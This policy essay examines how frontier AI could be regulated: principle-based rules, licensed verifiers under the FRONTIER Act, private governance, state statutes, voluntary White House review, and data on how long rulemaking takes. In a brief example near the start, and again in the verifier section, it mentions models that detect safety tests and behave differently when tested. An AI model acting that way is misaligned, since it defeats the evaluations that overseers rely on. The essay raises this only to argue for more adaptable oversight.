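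Under a principle-based rule, the agency sets the goal through notice and comment. Each developer then chooses a method and justifies it, and the regulator judges whether the method is adequate. This would matter in the earlier example, where new models were found to behave differently when they detect a test for help with biological weapons. If a rule named the old test, the agency would have to keep accepting its results until it finished another round of notice and comment. If the rule instead required that models not give such help, the developer's evidence would stop being adequate as soon as the discovery undermined it, and the regulator could ask for better evidence the next day.

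Schuett and colleagues would begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's capacity. The requirements would probably become more specific as safety practices matured. They say this advice depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators with limited expertise and information can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Checking work is often easier than doing it, but a developer's case for its model may rest on internal experiments that an official cannot repeat. Without enough staff and access, the regulator would in effect be taking the developer's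 word. Bullock warns that a government cannot build this expertise in days or even months, which is a reason to start before the rules are due.

The July FRONTIER Act already mixes specific rules with principles. Under one specific rule, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Verifiers would also apply a principle, assessing whether a developer's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to speed up medical research could claim enormous benefits, and the test's definition gives no method for comparing them with a small chance of mass death.

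### Who decides what a vague rule means

Critics of broad principles can point to state law. California requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with a short, general description of its practices, and Bullock sees no realistic way to make it provide more under the statute. He expects a similar problem in Illinois, where a new law will require audits that follow "generally accepted" standards. Companies will choose and pay their auditors, so he expects the auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. The July FRONTIER Act uses very similar wording for its yearly audits of large developers, but it bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other.

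Vagueness can also shift power to the regulator's staff. If a rule requires only that safeguards be adequate, developers will ask what that means, and officials will answer in guidance, meetings and letters. These answers aren't formally binding, but a company that needs approval will usually follow them. The real requirements would then develop outside the docket, where other people could neither comment on them nor easily challenge them in court. A company that did resist could argue that it had no fair warning of what the rule required, a serious defense against a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

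A rule can meet much of this objection by letting developers choose their test methods but requiring strict justification. It could require each developer to name its tests, publish the results, and state in advance which result would stop a release. The xAI document would not satisfy such a rule, however the company ran its tests. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, which would make their specific promises enforceable. But a company could change a promise first and publish its justification up to 30 days later. Only the Under Secretary's minimum requirements would prevent it from weakening its framework, so those requirements need to be specific.

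Publication helps outsiders only if they can read the important parts. The July bill would let developers redact material to protect trade secrets, security and the measures that prevent risks, and the last category could include much of what an independent researcher would want to check. The bill would allow the Under Secretary to write rules on how developers must justify redactions, but would not require it. Requiring those rules would add little burden and would give universities and advocacy groups a better chance of noticing a weak test.

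The regulator's own interpretations of the rule should also go through public comment. When officials reject a developer's method, they can issue a written order with reasons, which the company can challenge and other developers can learn from. Officials can then propose the interpretations that have lasted as amendments to the rule, which would open them to comment. The yearly review in section 3 would be a good time to do this. As drafted, though, the Under Secretary could review the framework rules, decide against changes and publish no explanation. The same section requires a published explanation when the Under Secretary reviews the compute threshold, and Congress could extend that duty to the framework rules by adding one sentence.

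## The case for governing frontier AI outside public rulemaking

Some people who support government oversight of frontier AI would rather not have an agency write many rules, however well Congress designs the process. One proposal is to license private bodies to write the tests and keep them up to date. California, New York and Illinois have put developers' duties directly into statute. For most of 2026, the Trump administration simply asked companies for what it wanted. Each approach saves time, usually by giving up something that notice and comment offers outsiders.

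### Private regulators with a public license

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts the usual worry that officials will defer to developers who know more than they do. He also expects other industries to lobby an AI regulator. Lawyers, schools, hospitals and media companies could lose work to AI and press for rules that make AI products less useful, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check the output. Ball thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly and that a technical agency would let them avoid doing so.

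Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The Commerce Department has enforced export controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022 with support from both parties, but by his account in 2025, the bureau in charge was short of money and used outdated computer systems. This concern reasonably applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would put its Under Secretary in the same department.

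Under Ball's plan, a state legislature or Congress would create a commission to license private organizations that set safety and security standards. Applicants would need technical and legal credibility and proven independence from the industry. Each developer could sign up with any licensed body, or with none. The body would check the developer against its published standards, certify it if it passed, and audit it once a year. In exchange, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. The developer would lose this protection if the body withdrew the certificate, or if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission would periodically audit the private bodies and decide whether to renew their licenses. It could revoke the license of a body that behaved negligently, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

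Almost none of this needs notice and comment. Ball would deny the commission broad rulemaking power because he fears political interference and a gradual widening of its mission. A licensed body that found a flaw in a test could replace the test within days. It would also check a whole company, so it would have less need to decide when an update amounts to a new model. Ball notes that developers already change their models almost weekly.

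The protection from lawsuits is the main reason for a developer to join. Ball disagrees here with Dickinson, who wants judges to adapt negligence and product liability law to AI case by case. Ball argues that the first standards would then depend on the facts of whichever cases happened to arise, that judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write them, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. He compares a developer to a telephone company, which fraud victims can't sue just because a swindler used its lines. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse a swindler's requests, while a telephone company can do much less. Because joining is optional, a developer that expects to win its lawsuits has little reason to accept a yearly audit.

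### Verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill uses the same licensing idea but makes verification compulsory for the largest developers. Fathom, which supports independent verification and had Ball as a fellow when he wrote his plan, welcomed the bill partly because it does not fix one testing method in statute.

An organization that wanted a license would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require the plan to name the applicant's benchmarks and methods, describe how it would get a developer to fix a weakness, and set out its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Notice and comment would apply to the licensing rules but not to each plan, so a licensed verifier should be able to update its tests without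 waiting for a new rule.

A verifier hired by a developer would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. The verifier would also have to report within seven days of concluding that new evidence undermined an earlier favorable finding. If it found that new models could detect its tests, it could warn the government long before an agency could amend a rule that named those tests.

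An outdated rule stays in force until the agency replaces it, but a verifier with obsolete methods would lose its license. Officials would need to understand the tests about as well as the verifier does to judge whether its methods were obsolete. The bill leaves it to the licensing rules whether licenses expire, while Ball's commission would review each license periodically. If there were only two or three verifiers, revoking one license could leave some of the largest developers without a verifier, so an official might tolerate old methods for another year. Officials could more easily order a verifier to update its methods by a fixed date, and the licensing rules could allow such orders.

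The system would start slowly, because the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to issue the licensing rules and licensed such a verifier the next day, the duty to hire one would take effect about 18 months after enactment.

### Who pays the verifier

Under the July bill, the developer would hire its own verifier and presumably pay it. Only the largest developers would have to hire one, so there might be only a handful of clients. A verifier that lost one of them for being too strict could lose much of its income.

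Ball would discourage certifying bodies from being lenient by making leniency risky for their clients. If the commission revoked a body's license, every developer the body had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. It would work only if developers believed the commission would use it, and revocation would be more disruptive if more developers shared a body.

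Staffing is also difficult because much of the expertise is in the frontier companies, and people who leave them may still hold a financial stake. Ball suggests making such people sell their holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, or capping their share of the staff. He also expects private donors to fund some of the bodies, which would make them less dependent on fees. The July bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and audit their own staff and leadership for independence. GAO would report to Congress every year on the verifiers' independence. A developer could apparently still drop a strict verifier for a milder one unless the licensing rules forbade it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment that tries to reproduce earlier findings, which may be the most useful safeguard if officials use it to have one verifier check another.

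Lawsuits would do little to keep verifiers honest. If a model caused a catastrophe after a licensed verifier assessed it, victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A verifier that followed the act and the Under Secretary's rules would have a complete defense. It might still lose its license, unless it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That exception is sensible, but it would give verifiers a reason to list every conceivable weakness, much as firms raise every conceivable issue in a docket. Officials might then have trouble picking out the serious warnings.

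Outsiders would see the results late and only in part. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days of receiving it. Federal and state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review excessive redactions, but a university laboratory could not. The bill also exempts the Under Secretary's copies of the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public could not use that law to request them. Its licensing provisions give outsiders no chance to criticize a verifier's tests before the verifier uses them. The Under Secretary could fix that with little delay by requiring applicants to publish their plans, without the security-sensitive parts, and taking comments before granting a license.

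Some supporters of stronger federal oversight would accept private verifiers alongside government authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, insists that the government approve any private assurers and keep the authority to act when they fail. The July bill meets that condition on paper, since the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order regardless of its verifier's conclusions.

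### Duties written into state law

If a legislature writes the duties itself, it can do without licensed verifiers and much of the rulemaking. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine state, international and industry approaches to frontier AI and lists four duties they all share. Developers must adopt a safety framework, assess their models' risks, take measures to reduce them, and publish the framework, often with redactions. California's S.B. 53 (signed in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (signed that December) and Illinois's S.B. 315 of 2026 follow this pattern.

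The states differ on details. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California and Illinois generally allow 15 days. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Illinois requires developers to hire an outside auditor, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they used one.

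These laws were fairly quick to make. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 and signed its successor a year later. They also need little updating, because they leave most of the content to the developers, who can rewrite their frameworks as their models change. But the same freedom allows a company like xAI to comply with a short, general document.

The definition of who is covered goes out of date much faster. California and New York apply their main duties to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. As of May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group whose figures CSIS uses, tracked only three models above that computing threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are estimates, but the list had no model from Anthropic, whose Mythos model had alarmed the White House a month earlier with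 its ability to find software flaws.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics warned that the fixed threshold in S.B. 1047 could eventually catch routine models and could also miss efficient ones. Newsom said he vetoed the bill partly because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones. An early version of S.B. 53 would have had the attorney general propose new legislation if less well-funded developers became dangerous, but legislators dropped the provision.

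Developers fared well in the legislative process. An early version of the New York bill required outside evaluations, which legislators removed after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". California's legislators added a similar requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025, a month after a report commissioned by Newsom recommended outside evaluations, but removed it from the final text. New York also dropped its protections for whistleblowers. CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed and that those that passed match what the industry was already doing. OpenAI liked the outcome and asked Congress to copy it. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's June 2026 blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

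That does not prove capture, since some developers may have adopted good practices before the law required them, and Illinois kept the audit requirement that the other two states had rejected. Anyone could also track changes between versions of a bill. But legislators, unlike agencies, do not have to answer comments or explain why they deleted a clause, and a court will not strike down a statute merely because legislators gave poor reasons for it.

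### Voluntary review and the GPT-5.6 delay

The executive branch moved faster than the states. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. Around the same time, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

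An early draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with certain models before the public could use them. *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the administration expected President Trump to sign the draft on May 21 but postponed the signing while officials argued over how to balance oversight and innovation. The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days, made participation voluntary, and ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

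Officials had 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models the system covered, and a framework through which developers could offer early access and seek the government's view. Under section 553, an agency would have had to publish its proposed criteria and take comments on them. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers. But the government could still publish the rest of the framework, such as how long a review lasts or what a company can do if it disagrees.

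The order was stricter with the government's own agencies, calling for mandatory directives to strengthen civilian agencies' cybersecurity with AI. Akin Gump expects these directives to change what contractors must supply. The government can thus influence AI companies as a customer, without regulating them.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that ended public access to Anthropic's newest models. On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but gave access only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company had planned an open release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The delay lasted 12 days, less than half the time the order allows for early access.

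### The charge of licensing without a statute

In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now determines what standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. He worries that officials could accept one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. But he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

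The administration's defense rests largely on the June order's text, which expressly disclaims any mandatory license. Akin Gump sees the shorter review period as part of a choice to work with industry and protect American competitiveness instead of imposing broad requirements. On this account, OpenAI received a request and agreed to it. The 12-day delay was also a light burden, since an ordinary license can take far longer. Conner infers from the timing that OpenAI complied partly because of what had happened to Anthropic, though he cites no company statement confirming this. The inference is natural, because the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market when OpenAI was deciding how to respond.

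His charge of secrecy is stronger. Nobody outside the process can tell what officials looked for in GPT-5.6 or whether they would treat the next company the same way. A court might never review the request either, because an informal request probably isn't a final action that can be challenged under the APA, and OpenAI, the company with the clearest injury, had agreed to the delay. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only under a statute that requires disclosure, gives companies access to the courts and perhaps allows Congress to override the decision. Obernolte and Trahan also argued in June that the executive order was insufficient and that lasting rules would need Congress.

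### The September accord and its auditors

On September 29 the administration tried a more public kind of agreement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump signed it at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised strong internal controls on their models, an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditor's reports. The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into laws and regulations later.

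Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. The reported participants were politicians and executives, and Trump planned to consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was still under discussion.

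The commitments had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, adds that the controls should help keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

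The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while the July bill would give the Under Secretary six months just to write the licensing rules for verifiers. But hiring an auditor takes much less time than completing an audit, and the accord sets no deadline for the audits. Each company will write its own minimum standards, choose its own auditor and send the findings to its own board. None of the commitments that Stan lists requires a company to publish the findings, so a researcher who suspected that a review was too lenient might have nothing to check.

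## How long federal rules take

Voluntary commitments and private verifiers appeal partly because notice-and-comment rulemaking has a reputation for taking years. Several researchers have timed large numbers of federal rules, and their averages range from about eight months to more than five years. The averages differ mostly because the researchers timed different rules and started counting at different points.

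### Most rules finish within two years

Data on how long federal rules take usually come from the Unified Agenda, a list of rules in progress that the government publishes twice a year. Each rule keeps the same identification number from its first listing to its final publication, so researchers can track thousands of rules by computer.

In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used the Agenda to study every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. According to Cary Coglianese's review in the journal Jotwell, they timed 14,495 rules that agencies began between 1988 and 2006. They estimated that most took well under two years from proposal to final rule.

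Yackee and Yackee also tested whether the procedures McGarity blames are associated with delay, controlling for budgets, deadlines and other factors. The typical rule that went through White House review finished sooner than one that did not. They suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules the White House will read. But review was associated with extra delay for a minority of rules that were already very slow for other reasons, and a frontier AI rule could easily be one of them. Departments with bigger budgets also finished rules sooner, which suggests that a new office could be slower if Congress underfunds it.

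O'Connell's *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2008) used Agenda reports from 1983 to 2003 to average the time from proposal to final action at ten agencies. The Commerce Department was the fastest at 244 days, and Health and Human Services was the slowest at 761. Nine of the ten averaged under two years, including EPA at 622 days. The pending AI bills would put their regulator in Commerce, but the department's low average is probably due largely to routine fishing rules, since it also manages fisheries.

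O'Connell concluded that rulemaking does not look greatly ossified. Agencies also issued more than 690 proposals in almost every year she studied. But she noted that these findings don't measure how much staff time a rule takes, how many rules agencies would have written under less scrutiny, or whether the finished rules were good.

The Agenda data start too late to show whether rulemaking slowed in the 1970s, when McGarity thinks the trouble began. Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, therefore searched the *Federal Register* for every notice-and-comment rule the Interior Department proposed from 1950 to 1990. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout the period and regulate a wide range of subjects, from mining to endangered species. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules.

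The Interior Department's rulemaking slowed. It finished about 80 percent of the rules it proposed before 1976 within 200 days, and about 90 percent within a year. It finished only about 40 percent of later proposals within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and took roughly two years to finish 90 percent. Yackee and Yackee call this the strongest evidence of a change in their data, but they do not think it amounts to a breakdown. Only 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more.

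The extra time may have led to fuller explanations. The National Park Service, part of Interior, used an average of 849 words to publish a final rule in the early period and 4,014 in the later one. Yackee and Yackee quote a 1959 notice in which the department said it had considered all relevant matters, without saying what they were or whether anyone had raised any.

In the most recent count, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. They concluded that state agencies issue many rules, apparently quickly, and that fears about procedural constraints may be exaggerated. This is weaker evidence for a frontier AI rule than the federal counts, because agency leaders may overstate their own speed and few state rules have stakes as high as a national rule on the most capable models.

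### When the clock starts

Pierce (2012), a law professor at George Washington University, replied to the Interior study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He admits he isn't neutral, because he accepted the ossification thesis long ago. He praises the study as scholarship but objects that it leaves out all the work agencies do before they publish a proposal. He blames the courts for most of that work.

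Suppose that on March 1, 2027, staff at the new Commerce office start work on a rule for testing frontier models. The office first lists the rule in the Unified Agenda on October 1, 2027, publishes its proposal on September 5, 2028, and publishes the final rule on December 3, 2029.

| Where the clock starts | Date | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the proposal | September 5, 2028 | 454 days (about 15 months) |
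| First listing in the Agenda | October 1, 2027 | 794 days (about 26 months) |
| Start of staff work | March 1, 2027 | 1,008 days (about 33 months) |

O'Connell or the Yackees would record 454 days and count the rule among those finished within two years. A researcher who started at the Agenda listing would record 794 days and count it as late. Only someone with access to the office's own files could calculate the full 1,008 days. All three figures would be correct, but 1,008 days is closest to what a regulator needs to know to estimate how far a new rule will lag behind the technology.

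An agency can spend years preparing a proposal and then finish the public part quickly, so advocates sometimes argue about a rule's speed while measuring different periods. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected in *‘Midnight Rules’ Take Years to Cross the Finish Line* to calling rules "rushed" just because an outgoing administration finished them, since some had taken almost four years. The American Action Forum, a think tank, accused the group of excluding data and choosing arbitrary timelines, citing an efficiency rule for clothes washers that went from proposal to final rule in 97 days.

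Few researchers have tried to measure how long agencies work on a rule before proposing it. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that EPA spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and another year and a half finishing it. Pierce applied the same ratio to Interior's rules and concluded that most of them would have taken six to eight years, including the time before the proposal.

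That is a stretch, because EPA's rules on toxic emissions have little in common with many of Interior's rules, such as those on hunting or vocational training, and there is no reason to assume that Interior spent as long preparing them. Pierce also started from two years, the time in which Interior finished the vast majority of its rules, although it finished more than half within one year. Applying the same ratio to one year gives less than four years. The EPA average of five and a half years is still very useful, because EPA's rules resemble a frontier AI rule much more closely than most of Interior's do.

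Counting only the time until the final rule is published can also understate how long rulemaking takes. Wagner, Barnes and Peters found that EPA kept changing many of these rules for years after publication in response to petitions and lawsuits. When a final rule appears, a developer might still not have a settled answer about exactly what tests it must run.

### Big rules and small ones

Pierce's other main objection is that nobody should expect an ordinary rule to be slow. Like McGarity, he limits the thesis to controversial, high-stakes rules, and he blames himself and others for using the phrase "rulemaking ossification" too loosely. These are roughly the economically significant rules. Agencies issue only about a hundred of those a year among thousands of others, so one can learn little about them from an average across all rules.

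Many federal rules are very small. FR Tracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, a website that follows recent rules, gives a median of 168 days from proposal to final rule for a sample of 100 rules. The fastest amended a list of approved casks for storing spent nuclear fuel.

Between 1974 and 1990, the Interior Department's Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60 percent of its endangered species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with nearly all of its other rules. Yackee and Yackee suggest that political controversy and complex scientific evidence may explain the gap. Both would also affect a rule on whether an AI model can help someone build a biological weapon.

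Researchers disagree about how widely this applies. O'Connell reports that she and Jacob Gersen found significant rules take longer, but in a 2010 paper the Yackees found no extra delay for economically significant rules. Pierce wrote in 2012 that nobody had systematically studied a large set of such rules. Since then, two groups with opposite political aims have published figures, and both measured time from a rule's first Agenda listing.

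*Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, published a study of 361 economically significant rules that agencies issued between 2005 and 2014. The median rule took 401 days, and almost half took less than a year. Without the 22 rules that agencies issued with no proposal or earlier listing, the median was 440 days. The article concludes that agencies face too few obstacles.

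The advocacy group Public Citizen analyzed economically significant rules back to 1996 in *Unsafe Delays* (2016) and reported that they were taking longer than ever. The average over the whole period was 2.4 years, according to its *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016). The average was 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished so far in 2016.

The two results conflict less than they seem to because Cato reported a median and Public Citizen reported an average. A few extremely slow rules can raise an average a lot but hardly affect a median. In Cato's sample, six rules took more than ten years and another 34 took more than five. Those 40 rules alone would account for more than seven months of the average for all 361. So a typical economically significant rule may take little more than a year from its first listing, while a sizable minority takes far longer.

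Public Citizen's rising trend is less certain. Its yearly averages group rules by when they finish, so completing a few very old rules can raise an average sharply even if new rules are moving at the usual speed. Public Citizen's study of midnight rules found that rules finished during the last two presidential transitions had been in development for longer than average. Some of the increase near the end of the Obama administration may likewise come from agencies finishing old rules. Weissman (2016), the president of Public Citizen, told a House hearing that major rules take a full presidential term. That was about right for rules finished in early 2016, but well above the group's average for the whole period.

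Rulemaking time varies more between agencies than between the two studies. In the Cato sample, the agency that runs Medicare, many of whose major rules are yearly payment updates, typically needed just over a year. EPA's air office needed two and a half years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose rules nearly always meet strong industry opposition, finished only four major rules in ten years, and they took a decade on average. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, cites a figure of almost four years for EPA's economically significant rules, based on Public Citizen's data.

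Agencies sometimes publish an advance notice asking for information before they draft a proposal, and an AI regulator might well want to do so. Safety+Health, a magazine on workplace safety, reports that in the same study, economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. The notice itself may not cause the delay, since agencies are more likely to use one when a subject is difficult or contentious.

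### Rules that never enter the count

The timings also depend on which rules are counted. O'Connell timed only rules that agencies completed. Yackee and Yackee left withdrawn rules out of their Interior timings because agencies do not reliably report when they abandon a proposal. If a new president took office in January 2029 and withdrew the invented AI rule a month later, none of the three clocks would include the almost two years of work on it.

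An agency can usually drop an unfinished proposal for any reason without taking comments. O'Connell found that cabinet departments withdrew the most rules in 1995, just after Republicans took control of Congress, and in 2001 and 2002, after they took the White House. If an agency began work on an economically significant rule in 2027 and took 2.4 years, Public Citizen's average, the rule would still be unfinished at the next presidential inauguration, and the new administration could drop it.

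A rule that an agency decides not to propose is even harder to see. OSHA's ten-year average covers the four major rules it finished, not any it considered too much trouble to begin. An agency that gave up on rulemaking altogether would not appear in the timings. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test whether agencies had stopped proposing controversial rules.

The Interior study could test whether agencies had stopped proposing rules in general, and Interior had not. The department's average rose from about 72 proposals a year in 1955-1975 to about 111 in 1976-1990, partly because Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. It finished nearly 89 percent of its proposals in the first period and nearly 88 percent in the second. Pierce's reply does not refute these findings, but it weakens the claim that an agency writing a costly and contested rule can expect to move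 as quickly as Interior did, because the study did not separate such rules from the rest.

Pierce concedes a point by calling the slowdown at Interior relatively small, although the share of rules that the department finished within 200 days fell by half. He also argues that the comparison uses the wrong years. Courts had already started to burden rulemaking before 1975, and the Supreme Court removed some of the burden in 1973 and 1978 by stopping lower courts from demanding oral hearings. He would compare modern rules with those from before 1906, when Congress first imposed mandatory procedures on an agency and told courts to review its decisions.

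His example is the board of steamboat inspectors that Congress created in 1852. Free from judicial review, the board took steps that cut boiler explosions by 80 percent within five years. The federal auto safety agency, by contrast, needed almost 20 years to write a rule on a single well-known hazard. Two cases cannot show how long a typical rule would take without court review. McGarity told the Yackees over dinner that the proper comparison is with how rulemaking ought to work, and they suspect that nobody can test that version of the thesis.

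Whether rulemaking is slower than it was in 1960 hardly matters for frontier AI. A testing rule is late if developers have already replaced the models it was written for.

Agencies may also choose their pace. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that agencies hurry to finish rules when the political climate is favorable and hold them back when it is not. If so, some rules take a long time because the agency is waiting for a friendlier Congress, president or court, and others finish quickly because it is rushing before an election. Their durations are poor measures of how long the procedure itself takes.

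Cato cites the Obama administration's record as an example of how political will can speed up rulemaking. By the end of 2012, the administration had issued 26 major rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation, and 35 under the Affordable Care Act. Congress passed both laws in 2010, so the count includes only rules finished in less than three years. These rules show that agencies can move quickly on a president's priorities, but not how often they do.

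### Which figures fit a frontier AI rule

A first rule on testing frontier models would have high stakes, so average times for all rules are a poor guide to how long it would take. Medians for economically significant rules are also a poor guide if many of those rules are routine payment updates. EPA is a better comparison because it also has to write safety rules about complicated technology, using evidence that the regulated companies partly control.

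Measured from the first Agenda listing, a typical significant rule from EPA's air office took two and a half years, and the average economically significant EPA rule took almost four. The toxic air pollution rules took EPA an average of five and a half years, including preparation. O'Connell cites a GAO study of significant rules from the late 1990s, which found that EPA, the Food and Drug Administration and the auto safety agency generally finished only two-thirds to three-quarters of such rules within two years of the end of the comment period.

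A reasonable guess is therefore that the AI rule would take two and a half to four years from its first public listing under ordinary procedures, plus some months of preparation before that. A simple disclosure rule, or any rule the White House badly wanted, might take less time. If most developers opposed the rule as strongly as industry tends to oppose OSHA, it could take much longer. Later amendments should be faster, because the agency would already have staff, data and a legal theory. But even if an amendment took only 15 months from proposal to final rule, as in the invented example, developers could release several new models in that time.

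Whether Congress could shorten these periods depends on what causes them, which nobody knows with confidence. A Legal Planet post lists technical difficulty, procedure and politics as possible causes but finds no hard evidence on how much each contributes. In the post's own analysis of five years between 2002 and 2012, formal White House review made up about 6 percent of total rulemaking time for economically significant rules.

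For a rule that takes two and a half years, that is less than two months. Exempting AI rules from White House review, which Mark and Scher would like Congress to consider, might save less time than the legal limit of 90 days per review suggests. It could save more if agencies spend a long time preparing for the review or negotiating with the White House beforehand, which the figures do not include. If most of the delay comes from working out which tests are any good, a sound rule could still take years even if Congress removed every procedural step.

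Better data could settle much of this. A researcher would need a large sample of economically significant rules, with the dates when staff began work and when each rule was first listed, proposed and made final, and the hours that staff spent on each stage. The sample would also have to include rules that agencies withdrew or had not finished. Statisticians already have methods for handling such cases, which medical researchers routinely use for patients who leave a trial or are still alive when it ends. Some of the data is public. The journal that published O'Connell (2015), *Agency Rulemaking and Political Transitions*, also posted her data on proposals, final actions and durations, much of it covering 1983 to 2010.

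The start of staff work would be the hardest date to find, so Yackee and Yackee suggest studying rules that a statute specifically required and measuring from the date the statute took effect. Dodd-Frank would suit this well because it required agencies to write hundreds of rules at once. A researcher could follow all of them, including those that no agency ever proposed, and compare the difficult technical rules with the routine ones.

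## Whether deadlines and emergency procedures speed rules up

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to finish rules of a kind that might take EPA years. Congress has set rulemaking deadlines many times before. Between 1996 and 2014 the Unified Agenda listed more than 2,600 rulemaking deadlines with specific dates, so researchers can check whether agencies finish rules faster when Congress sets a deadline.

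### What a deadline buys

A party that controls both Congress and the White House has good reason to rush its agencies' rules, because it will eventually lose one of the two and its opponents will inherit any unfinished rules. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, tested this idea with the rulemaking deadlines in laws from 1995 to 2014 and the speed at which agencies finished rules from 1997 to 2014. Congress was more likely to set deadlines when one party controlled both branches. Agencies also finished rules faster in those years, and statutory deadlines sped them up further.

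Deadlines seem to work best when the president and the majority in Congress want the same thing. An AI statute might lack that advantage. Although the pending bills have drawn support from both parties, the Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary agreements, and a deadline that Congress imposed on a reluctant White House could do much less.

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* finds that deadlines speed up rulemaking modestly on average. Congress sets most deadlines for a few agencies and tends to set them for more important rules. If those rules are slower anyway, a simple comparison of rules with and without deadlines would understate how much deadlines speed them up. But agencies under a deadline are more likely to issue interim final rules, so some of the extra speed may come from postponing public comment. Yackee, in the *Administrative Law Review*, concludes that agencies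 are "at best, imperfectly responsive" to Congress even when it uses tools like deadlines.

Agencies miss deadlines about as often as they meet them. R Street (2015), a libertarian think tank, found that agencies had missed 1,400 of the 2,684 deadlines with specific dates in the Unified Agenda. It also cites narrower counts by the American Action Forum, which found that agencies had missed 47 percent of the deadlines in the Affordable Care Act, and Public Citizen, which found a failure rate of 78 percent among 159 rules with deadlines in 2011.

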